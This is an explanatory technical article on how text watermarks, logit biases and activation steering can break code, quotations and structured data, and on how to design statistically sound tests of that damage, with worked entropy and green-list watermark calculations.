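# When Watermarks, Logit Biases and Steering Degrade Code, Quotation and Structured Data

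## How a model picks its next token, and where safety measures step in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. Developers have built several safety measures that act while the model is choosing the next piece, without changing its trained weights. These are called sampling-time interventions. A watermark shapes the choices so that a detector can later tell where the text came from. A ban blocks particular words. Steering shifts the model's internal state, for instance towards safer answers.

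Watermarks, logit biases and steering all need the model to have a choice of next token. In an essay it usually has many, since one adjective often works as well as another. But a line of code, a word-for-word quotation or a data file in a fixed format may allow only one. A measure then either changes that token and breaks the output, or is too weak to have any effect.

This became a practical matter in August 2026, when EU rules began requiring AI providers to mark generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists a text watermark on the company's current models wherever they run, including in Claude Code, its programming tool.

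### From scores to words

The pieces are tokens: words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Here $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities when below 1 and flattens them when above 1.

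Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could well continue with "grey" or "overcast" but hardly with "sugary". Give the three words made-up logits, treat each as one token and ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and the probabilities come out like this:

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 61.1% |
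| overcast | 4 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 37.1% |
| sugary | −2 | 0.07% | under 0.001% | 1.8% |

The model then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, here "grey". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 "overcast" turns up about a quarter of the time and "sugary" once in 1,500 draws. To exclude very unlikely tokens, many systems add a cut-off called top-p, or nucleus sampling. AWS's *Request and Response*, a manual page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, describes ranking the tokens from most to least likely and adding up their probabilities until the total reaches p. With p at 0.9, the model can still draw "grey" or "overcast", but not "sugary".

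Programmers who use a model through its API have usually been able to set these values themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 now return an error for any non-default temperature or top-p, according to Anthropic's release notes. Several older Claude models still accept other values, but Anthropic warns that the output may not reliably carry the watermark in those cases.

### Measuring choice in bits

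Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain the next token is. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

When two tokens each have probability 0.5, each contributes 0.5 × 1 bits, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as one coin toss. When one token has probability 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001, the first contributes 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.0014 bits, and the alternative contributes 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.0100 bits. The total is roughly 0.011 bits, so it takes about 88 tokens like that to match the entropy of one coin toss.

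Most of that 0.011 comes from the less likely token. A hidden signal at such a position therefore depends mainly on the one case in a thousand where the model writes that token, which in code is often a mistake. Top-p sampling with any cut-off below 0.999 keeps only the more likely token, which reduces the entropy to exactly zero.

Short programs make the problem worse. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the human-written solutions in three common programming benchmarks average only 57 tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.999, a whole solution would hold about 0.65 bits of entropy. Real solutions hold more because a few of their tokens are less predictable.

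Entropy also depends on the length of the context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a peak near zero that emerges as the context grows, consisting of tokens that have become almost perfectly predictable. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that, on books, average uncertainty falls by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token as the context grows from sixteen tokens to about a hundred kilobytes. A model working from a long document therefore has less freedom, on average, than one starting from a short prompt, even in ordinary prose.

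### Why code, quotation and data leave little room

A constrained task has few acceptable outputs. Code is the best-studied case. Suppose a program contains a list called `prices`, and someone asks a model for a new list with 20% tax added. The model might write the line below. Under it, `f` marks a free choice and `x` marks a token that the context more or less forces. These marks are based on judgement rather than measurement.

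```
taxed = [price * 1.2 for price in prices]  # add 20% tax
fffff x xfffff x xxx xxx xxxxx xx xxxxxxx  f fffffffffff
```

The new list could have almost any name, and the comment could say anything sensible or be left out. The brackets, the keywords `for` and `in`, the number and the name of the existing list have almost no alternatives, although the opening bracket is a borderline case because Python has other ways to build a list. The first `price` could just as well be `p` or `cost`, but the second has to match it or the program fails.

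The only real choice in a quotation is where to start and stop. Once the model has written "Four score and seven", the next word has to be "years". Structured data is similarly constrained. In a JSON record, the format determines the quotation marks, colons and field names, and the facts determine the values, so the model has no choice about what to write in a record of France's capital.

Measurements of generated code support this. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) computed the entropy of more than 210,000 tokens of Verilog, a chip-design language, as a specially trained model wrote them. Over 80% of the tokens had entropy below 0.15, and only a small minority exceeded 0.6. Module headers, port lists and white space had entropy near zero. *WaterMod* (2025) also reports lower average entropy for programming and school mathematics problems than for continuations of ordinary web text.

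Entropy is distributed similarly when a model reasons in words. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as it worked through competition mathematics. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most predictable tokens included fragments of source code, word endings and parts of formulas. Both this paper and *EARL* define entropy with "log" and don't specify the base. If they mean the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, multiplying the figures by 1.44 converts them to bits. In that case, 0.672 is nearly the entropy of a fair coin toss, and 0.01 is close to the entropy of the 0.999 token worked out above.

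It is less settled which tokens within a program are free to vary. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) sorted code tokens into a structural group of keywords, operators and delimiters and a content group of names and literal values. The content group had higher average entropy on every benchmark measured. In Shi and Gao's Verilog examples, however, the model was often uncertain about keywords such as `if` and `begin`, because they decide what the circuit does next, while literal numbers had near-zero entropy. Both findings may be right, since they concern different languages and models. Keywords that open a branch involve a choice that keywords closing it do not, so a token's grammatical type is only a rough guide to its entropy.

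How well a model knows a language also matters. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, had models write code for graphics chips in CUDA, the common language for the job, and in TVM IR, a much rarer one. Token entropy was higher in TVM IR for every model and every operation they tested. Safety measures therefore seem to have less room to change the choice of token in languages a model knows better.

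### Where each measure acts

Activation steering acts earliest, before the model computes its logits. The model passes its input through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes those numbers during generation, most simply by adding a fixed direction to them. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, counts several families that differ mainly in how they find the direction. Steering is meant to change the model's behaviour, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists uses that include closer attention to instructions, fewer invented facts, and safe responses without blanket refusal. It also warns that disturbing the activations can harm fluency or reasoning. The change affects all later computation, including the logits at positions where only one token is correct.

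Biases and bans act one step later, on the logits. OpenAI lets programmers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token on supported models, and −100 strongly discourages it. This is a direct but unreliable way to block words, because "time" with a leading space is a different token from "time" without it, and a model can still produce a word as a sequence of smaller tokens. Filters against copying can also work at this point by forbidding the token that would continue a protected passage, and format rules can forbid tokens that would make a data file invalid. One large family of watermarks makes a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, the green list, more likely by adding a constant to the logits of its tokens. A detector later counts the green tokens in a text to provide evidence of its provenance, meaning which model it came from.

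Other watermarks change the random draw instead of the logits. They use a secret key and the last few words to compute the "random" number that decides each choice, so anyone with the key can later check whether the choices fit. Such a watermark is distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the model's own. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which works on the draw. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both logit and draw watermarks as token control during generation, and notes that both often weaken substantially on short or low-entropy text.

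### What can happen to a near-certain token

The first published warning about such text came from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the green-list watermark. Before describing their method they set two strings next to each other. One is the stock sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The other is a loop in the programming language C:

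```
for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]
```

In both strings, the first few tokens largely determine the rest. Kirchenbauer and colleagues identified two problems that result. A person and a machine would complete either string in much the same way, so nobody can tell from the text who wrote it. And a watermark that did change the text would make it read oddly.

Their paper includes a "hard" version of the watermark that shows the second problem clearly. It forbids every token outside the green list, which is a random half of the vocabulary at each step. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is almost certain, but half the time the rule forbids it and forces the model into an error. Lee and colleagues show the same thing happening in code under a milder rule that only adds a bias. In a standard Python exercise, the model had written `return`, and its most likely next token was `sum`, which was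 correct. The watermark happened to boost `mean`, so the model wrote that instead and the program broke.

An experiment without watermarking suggests how sensitive these positions are. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest. Raising the temperature on the predictable tokens did far more harm than raising it on the uncertain ones, and could reduce the output to nonsense.

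The "soft" version of the green-list watermark avoids most such errors by adding only a modest constant to the favoured logits. A token with probability 0.999 leads its rival by about 6.9 in logits, so a bonus of 2 for the rival leaves the favourite well ahead. But the watermark then has almost no effect on the choice, and the token gives a detector no evidence because it would appear whether or not it was green. Low entropy weakened detection even in the favourable conditions of the 2023 paper's tests. These used news-style passages of 200 tokens from a small open model, with a threshold that would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages, and all of them when Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter with the lowest entropy. The passages it missed were typically ones where the model had quoted human writing from memory.

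No watermarking scheme can reliably make a token match a hidden code when only one token is possible at that position. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies watermarks that nobody without the key can distinguish from normal output, and lowers the entropy that a robust version needs. Its construction still requires a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch to carry a full bit of entropy each.

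The last option is to withhold the measure deliberately. Lee and colleagues apply the green-list bias only at steps where the entropy is above a chosen threshold, so `sum` after `return` would be left unbiased if the entropy there fell below it. Anthropic describes something that sounds similar, saying that "the watermark isn't applied" where an exact output is required, such as the answer to "2 + 2 =". But the article gives no threshold, and a watermark on the random draw would behave in nearly the same way without one, because a draw with a single likely result returns that result under almost any key. A reader of the finished code could not tell the two methods apart, but a detector can if it is able to recompute the entropy. Lee and colleagues exclude tokens below the threshold from the detector's count so that long runs of brackets and keywords do not obscure the few choices that carry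 the mark.

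## Testing whether a safety measure damages exact output

A team that plans to use a watermark or filter should test it on the kinds of exact output its users ask for. The team first measures how much choice each task leaves the model. It then picks a score that changes if even one character is wrong, compares outputs with and without the watermark or filter, and makes the test large enough to detect the losses that matter.

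### Profiling the workload

To build the profile, the team collects a few hundred real prompts for each kind of task, such as code completion, data extraction and ordinary chat. It runs the unmodified model on them at production settings and logs the entropy of the next token at every step. Anyone running an open model can compute this entropy from the logits. An API customer may see only the probabilities of the top few tokens. These give a lower bound on the entropy, because every missing token would add to it.

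*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) turns such a log into one number per prompt. For a prompt $x$, it samples $n$ responses with the watermark off, averages the next-token entropy at each position, and adds up the first $T$ positions:

$$\hat H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} H(x, y^{j}_{<i})$$

Here $y^{j}_{<i}$ is the part of response $j$ before position $i$. Four responses of 100 tokens were enough to sort prompts into groups by entropy and measure detection separately in each group. The same grouping works for measuring damage.

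Totals and averages can mislead because they don't show how entropy is spread across tokens. Suppose 90 of a program's 100 tokens have a probability of 0.999, at 0.011 bits each, and the other ten carry 2 bits each. The average is 0.21 bits, the same as for a text in which every token leaves a little choice. But a strong measure can only do harm at 90 of the program's positions, and could act safely at the other ten. The profile should therefore give, for each task, the share of tokens below a stated level such as 0.05 bits.

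Computing entropy both before and after temperature and top-p also helps, because some measures act before these steps and others after. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of watermarks, added the green-list bias before temperature scaling. At temperatures below 0.7, a detector needed only about 60 tokens to recognise the watermarked text. Watermarks applied to the random draw did far worse at low temperatures, because they act after temperature has sharpened the probabilities.

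### Choosing a score that registers one wrong character

Exact output needs a score that drops to zero when one character is wrong in a way that matters. The right score depends on the task, and each has a blind spot:

| Task | Score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | All unit tests pass | Errors that the tests never trigger |
| Quotation | Exact match with the source | A correct quotation of the wrong passage |
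| Structured data | The record fits its schema | A valid record with a false value, unless the test also compares values |
| Tool call | The call runs and returns a result | A successful call with the wrong argument |

Small error rates add up over a long output. Lee and colleagues note that one broken rule can stop a whole program from working. If a measure corrupts one token in a thousand and every error is fatal, it breaks a 57-token benchmark solution 5.5% of the time and a 1,000-token file 63% of the time. Short benchmark problems can therefore make a measure look much less damaging than it would be in a real project.

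The standard score for code is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark, estimate it by generating $n$ programs for each problem and counting the number $c$ that pass. They then average this over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

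The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. With ten programs, three of them correct, there are 252 ways to pick five, and 21 of those contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 83.2% here and is too low on average. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem to keep the estimate steady.

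Unit tests catch errors only in the cases they cover. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, so it might well miss the error if a watermark turned `<` into `<=`. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Pass@1 then fell by up to 19.3%, and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, across the models it evaluated.

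Scores that don't require running the code are easier to compute, but they miss more errors. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works poorly. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a common measure of text overlap, gave similar scores to many correct and incorrect programs. Many watermark studies measure quality with perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability of the tokens, so one error barely changes it. In a 400-token program, replacing a token of probability 0.999 with one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity by less than 2%.

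Perplexity can even favour bad output. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) describes a response that had collapsed into looping nonsense but had a lower perplexity than the unmodified model's answer (1.151 against 1.239), because repetition is easy to predict. Kaplan was testing ways to run models faster, but he lists watermarking and safety filtering among other uses for his method.

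His work also shows why token probabilities are a poor guide to how much an error matters. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote digits with an average confidence of 0.999 and punctuation marks with 0.989. Swapping a digit for a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a punctuation mark. In code, a misplaced comma may well do as much damage as a wrong digit, so these rates are specific to the prompts he used.

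Thumbs-up ratings are also weak evidence. Users may click before running the code, and the ratings usually combine all kinds of requests. If one request in ten is for code and a measure breaks 2% of the programs, only 0.2% of all responses get worse.

A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, is useful for prose, where there's no automatic check, but for code it should supplement the tests. It reads the code without running it, so it could overlook a wrong index in a long file. In Kaplan's experiment the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, never gave 6 or 7 points out of 7 to an answer that an automatic check had found wrong. However, those answers were to mathematics problems and short programming tasks, and they were written by small models whose mistakes may be easier to spot than one altered character.

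### Comparing outputs with and without the measure

The test should compare outputs generated with the measure to outputs generated without it, using the same prompts, temperature, top-p, length limit and hardware for both. Hardware matters because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added, which can differ between machines. Kaplan ran the same model on two machines with greedy decoding, and the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens.

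Two control runs help catch faults in the test. The first samples the unmodified model twice on every prompt. When Kaplan did this at temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B got the same result both times on only 31 of 40 hard problems. A measure that appears to change nine results out of 40 may therefore have done nothing. The second control runs the measure's code with its strength set to zero, which for a watermark means a bias of zero. Any difference then points to a software fault. A similar control exposed two defects in Kaplan's code that he would otherwise have mistaken for effects on quality.

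The test should use the same temperature that users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to make the results less noisy. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

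A watermark also needs testing with several secret keys, because the key decides which tokens get the bonus. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, show how much this can matter when the answer has to be one of a few fixed words. Suppose every prompt ends in "Answer:" and the watermark computes its green list from the last token. For a given key, the list is then the same for every question, so if it includes only one of "yes" and "no", the watermark biases every answer toward that word.

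Researchers found a 19% chance that a moderate watermark would reduce OPT-6.8B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to that of random guessing. The green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary, so the chance that one particular answer is green and the other red is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. A test with a single key would miss the problem about four times in five. Testing five keys would reveal it 65% of the time, and testing ten would reveal it 87% of the time. The same could happen in a JSON field that accepts only a few values, if the text before it is always the same. A report should therefore give the result for the worst key as well as the average.

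Pass@1 can also stay the same while the model's answers lose variety. Suppose the unmodified model solves each problem on half of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Then suppose a safety measure makes the model repeat one answer to each prompt, and that answer is correct for half the problems and wrong for the rest. Pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@10 falls to 50%.

Watermarks on the random draw can reduce variety between repeated outputs, because the same key and the same preceding words produce the same "random" number. Piet and colleagues suggest leaving 2.5% or 5% of tokens unmarked where a scheme needs more randomness. Variety matters to programmers who generate several solutions and keep one that passes. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

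### Making the test large enough

Suppose the unmodified model passes 90% of the time, and the team wants to detect a fall to 88%. The usual choices are a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it's real. If all the outputs are independent, each arm needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.88 \times 0.12}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

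HumanEval has 164 problems. At a pass rate of 90%, one score has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or 4.6 points. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is 6.5 points. With one program per problem and no pairing, the benchmark has 80% power to detect a fall only if it is about 11 points or more.

Pairing makes better use of the same outputs. It compares the two arms problem by problem, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Repeated samples help as well, by averaging out the luck of each draw. Miller's formula includes both:

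$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. $\omega^2$ describes how much the measure's true effect varies from problem to problem. $\sigma^2$ is the average variance from random sampling within a problem, and $K$ is the number of outputs per problem, each for arms A and B. With made-up values of 0.01 for $\omega^2$ and 0.045 for $\sigma^2$ in both arms, detecting the same two-point fall takes:

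| Design | Problems | Outputs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems in each arm, one output each | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Same problems, one output each | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Same problems, ten outputs each | 370 | 3,700 |
| Same problems, unlimited outputs | 200 | no limit |

Repeated samples reduce the number of problems the team needs, but not the total computation. In this example, HumanEval would still be slightly too small even with unlimited sampling, because sampling cannot reduce $\omega^2$. This limit matters if the team wants to draw conclusions about coding in general. If it cares only about HumanEval's 164 problems, it can ignore $\omega^2$.

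Measurements on real models show gains of a similar size. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest difference that would be statistically significant on HumanEval for typical pairs of models with a pass rate near 50%. That difference was 11 points without pairing or averaging over repeated samples, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are very similar, as a model and its watermarked version should be.

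Ten outputs for one problem aren't independent, so the analysis has to average them within the problem first or treat them as a cluster. Related questions cause the same difficulty. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It corrects for this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

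Even a careful test can produce a result that sounds more reassuring than it is. If a model passes 90% of HumanEval both with and without the safety measure, the reported result will be "no significant difference". But the unpaired 95% interval for that difference runs from −6.5 to +6.5 points, so the measure could be breaking one program in sixteen. A smaller test is more likely to miss real harm and produce the same verdict.

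A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a safety measure does no more than acceptable damage. The team decides in advance on the largest loss it would accept, say 2 points, and approves the measure only if the whole 95% interval for the change in score lies above −2. If the measure has no effect, it has an 80% chance of passing with about 3,500 independent outputs per arm.

Kaplan uses the two-sided version, an equivalence test, with a limit of 0.3 points on his seven-point scale. One of his controls shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still acceptable. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that should in theory leave output quality unchanged scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero but lies entirely within the limit.

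### What watermark benchmarks have found

Early benchmarks reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of output. Piet and colleagues concluded in 2023 that watermarks were ready for deployment. They had Llama-2-7B-chat write 300 book reports, stories and fake news articles, and the same model rated the results out of 100. The best settings lost no more than 2% in quality. But none of the three tasks had a single right answer. The experiments also used a new secret key for every output, so they could not measure the harm one unlucky key can do. Piet and colleagues also found that newer models concentrated probability on fewer possible next tokens, which makes watermarking harder.

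*WaterBench* (2023) covered nine tasks with inputs and outputs of different lengths. It first adjusted every watermark to the same detection strength, because a watermark can look harmless simply by being weak. On both Llama-2 chat models it tested, performance fell most on instruction-following tasks. *WaterSearch* (2025) used the same benchmark on models of about 7 billion parameters and added a dataset for code.

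Ajith and colleagues also matched the watermarks' strength, but objected that *WaterBench* had chosen rather arbitrarily among the settings that reach a given strength, so they searched for the one that raised perplexity least. They applied three green-list watermarks to three models of about 7 billion parameters and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. At the moderate strength, a detector caught 75% of 50-token texts with a false positive rate of 1%.

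| Task | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Classification with fixed labels | 10–20% on average, up to 100% with the worst key |
| Multiple choice | about 7% |
| Short answers | 10–15% |
| Longer output, mainly translation | 5–15% |

Even after this search, perplexity did not predict which tasks the watermark would degrade. Multiple-choice performance held up because the options were long, averaging 17 words in one dataset and 34 in the other. Long options contain similar shares of green tokens, so the watermark changes all their scores by about the same amount and rarely changes their order. It is more likely to reorder one-word labels, because their shares of green tokens can differ widely.

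*EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026), is a more recent paper and the most direct study of the problem. They argue that earlier evaluations mostly used a fixed level of entropy, and their benchmark covers three entropy levels and seven tasks. To compare eight watermarking methods fairly, they used an anchor dataset to search for each method's settings.

The methods performed inconsistently across the three levels. There was a clear trade-off between watermark detectability and output quality, and it varied with both the task and the entropy. Good results on news articles are therefore a poor guide to how the same watermark will affect code. Qin and colleagues also found that ordinary users' edits, made without trying to remove the watermark, could weaken its signal substantially. A team can lose detection this way even with settings that keep its code intact, so it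 should test detection on text that users have edited.

Phan and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of the field, which finds that most evaluations concentrate on detection and robustness and calls for tests of usefulness on each workload. Kaplan's study of faster models shows that an average can obscure large differences between tasks. Storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights at 3-bit precision lowered its score by 0.7 points overall, but by 0.09 on simple arithmetic and 1.11 on hard problems.

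### Common faults

Comparing a greedy baseline with a sampled treatment, such as a watermarked model run at temperature 0.7, mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of sampling. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one small model had its best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8, so changing the temperature can shift either score even without a watermark.

Using greedy decoding both with and without the safety measure can hide damage, because a logit bias then changes the output only if it lifts another token above the most likely one. Ajith and colleagues give this as the reason short answers suffered less than they had expected. A watermark that works through the random draw would pass such a test automatically, because greedy decoding makes no random draw.

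A large number of outputs doesn't make up for a small number of watermark keys. Ten thousand programs generated with two keys test only two ways of dividing the vocabulary. The margin of error has to include the variation between keys, and two keys are too few to estimate it.

The choice of model and problems can also hide damage. A weak model has few correct answers to lose. In Kaplan's tests, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B solved only 6 of 27 mathematics problems. A strong model may solve nearly every problem in an old benchmark using tokens that are much more probable than the alternatives. A moderate bias will change few of those tokens, but the model's harder work in production probably includes more choices between tokens with similar probabilities.

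Problems that the unmodified model solves only some of the time are more informative. The team should choose them using separate runs. If it keeps only the problems the model solved and reuses those runs as the baseline, the baseline will score 100% and almost any measure will look harmful.

Results from one model may not apply to another. Ajith and colleagues found some evidence that stronger models lose less. Under the original green-list watermark, LLaMA 7B kept 92% of its advantage over guessing across all tasks, and LLaMA 13B kept 94%. But on DROP, a reading test, the larger model kept only 81%, compared with 86% for the smaller one. These models date from 2023, so a team using a current model has to run the test again.

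## What a fixed bias towards chosen tokens does to code

The original green-list watermark adds the same bias at every step, whether the next token is a variable name that could be almost anything or a closing bracket that has to be there. Several later watermarks for code modify it, so the original's results are the baseline for judging them.

### How the green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues write each token in four steps:

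1. Compute a hash, a number that looks random, from the previous token and a secret key. Some versions use several previous tokens.
2. Use the hash to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green share, γ, is often a half.
3. Add a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities and draw the next token as usual.

Suppose token $k$ had probability $p_k$ before the bias, and all the green tokens together had probability $P_G$. The new probability is

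$$\hat p_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\delta}\,p_k}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)P_G} & \text{if } k \text{ is green} \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_k}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)P_G} & \text{if } k \text{ is red} \end{cases}$$

The shared denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. At δ = 2, $e^{\delta}$ is 7.39, so every green token becomes 7.39 times as likely relative to every red one.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds each green list from the text, counts the green tokens $|s|_G$ among all $T$ tokens, and compares the count with what chance would give:

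$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Unmarked text should have a z-score near 0 and exceed 4 by chance about 3 times in 100,000. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text scores above 4 when at least 129 of its tokens are green.

This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which describes code poorly. A full stop may follow `self` dozens of times in one Python file. If the hash uses only the previous token, that full stop has the same colour every time, and if that colour is green, the repetitions raise the score even of code that a person wrote. Counting each repeated pair of tokens once reduces the problem.

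### One token, then a hundred

Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and is red, while all other tokens are green. At δ = 2, its probability falls to 0.99 / (1 + 6.39 × 0.01), or 0.93, so the chance of an error rises from 1% to 7%.

The bias does more harm where the right token is the most likely one but not almost certain, as might happen in a choice between `<` and `<=`. With the same unlucky colouring, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.55, and one of 0.73 falls to 0.27, the largest drop possible at this δ.

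Small risks also add up over a program. Take 100 tokens, each with a right choice at 0.999 and a single wrong alternative at 0.001. Half the vocabulary is green, so a coin toss decides the colour of each:

| Right token | Wrong token | Share of positions | Chance of the right token at δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 25% | 99.90% |
| Red | Red | 25% | 99.90% |
| Green | Red | 25% | 99.99% |
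| Red | Green | 25% | 99.27% |

The average is 99.763%. Raising it to the power of 100 gives a 79% chance of a flawless program, compared with 90% without the watermark.

The example assumes that any wrong token ruins the program, that errors and colours are independent from one position to the next, and that the model samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off. It can overstate the risk, because some wrong tokens are harmless and top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove every error in this example. But it also leaves out tokens with a probability of only 0.9 or 0.73, which real programs contain and where the bias is much more likely to cause an error.

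### Why no single strength works

Changing δ in the same example shows the difficulty:

| δ | Chance of a flawless program | Expected green tokens out of 100 | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 88% | 50.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 79% | 50.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 58% | 50.5 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 26% | 51.3 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 4% | 53.2 | 0.65 |

A bias of δ = 5 breaks nearly every program but leaves the z-score far below 4. At δ = 2, almost nine in ten of the additional green tokens are mistakes. If only one version of a program is correct, every correct copy contains the same green tokens, so only broken copies can contain different ones.

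A usable signal must therefore come from tokens that are free to vary. Where many options are equally good, a δ of 2 raises the chance of a green token from 50% to 88%, which adds 0.38 green tokens per free choice. A 100-token program needs 20 extra green tokens to reach a z-score of 4, so about 53 of its tokens would have to be free to vary.

Lee and colleagues describe the same dilemma for real code, where a watermark strong enough to detect breaks the program. Ordinary text mostly avoids this problem because enough of its tokens can vary without causing errors.

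### Spike entropy and the 2023 bound

Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out how many green tokens a text should contain, given how much choice the model had. Their measure of choice is spike entropy:

$$S(p, m) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + m\,p_k}$$

Like ordinary entropy, it is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The constant $m$, called the modulus, depends on the watermark's settings:

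$$m = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^{\delta}-1)}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

If the spike entropy averages at least $S^*$ over a text of $T$ tokens, the expected number of green tokens is at least

$$E\,|s|_G \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma e^{\delta}\,T}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}\,S^*$$

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the modulus is 0.76, the bound is 0.88 × T × S*, and spike entropy ranges from 0.568 to almost 1. The bound guarantees 88% green tokens at the top of that range, but only half at the bottom, the same share as in unmarked text.

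The 200-token news passages in the 2023 paper had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The lower bound for such text is 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. Both are well above the 129 needed for detection. By contrast, the near-certain tokens in the 100-token program have a spike entropy of 0.5683, so the lower bound is 50.06 green tokens out of 100. One of the memorised passages that the detector missed, from a news interview, had a spike entropy of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.13, which means it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

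Because the bound depends on an average, free tokens can make up for forced ones elsewhere in the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues relied on this, expecting predictable stretches to occur within longer passages that offer enough choice of tokens. That may work for a chatbot's answer that surrounds ten lines of code with explanation, but not once the user copies only those lines into a file.

### Measured losses on code

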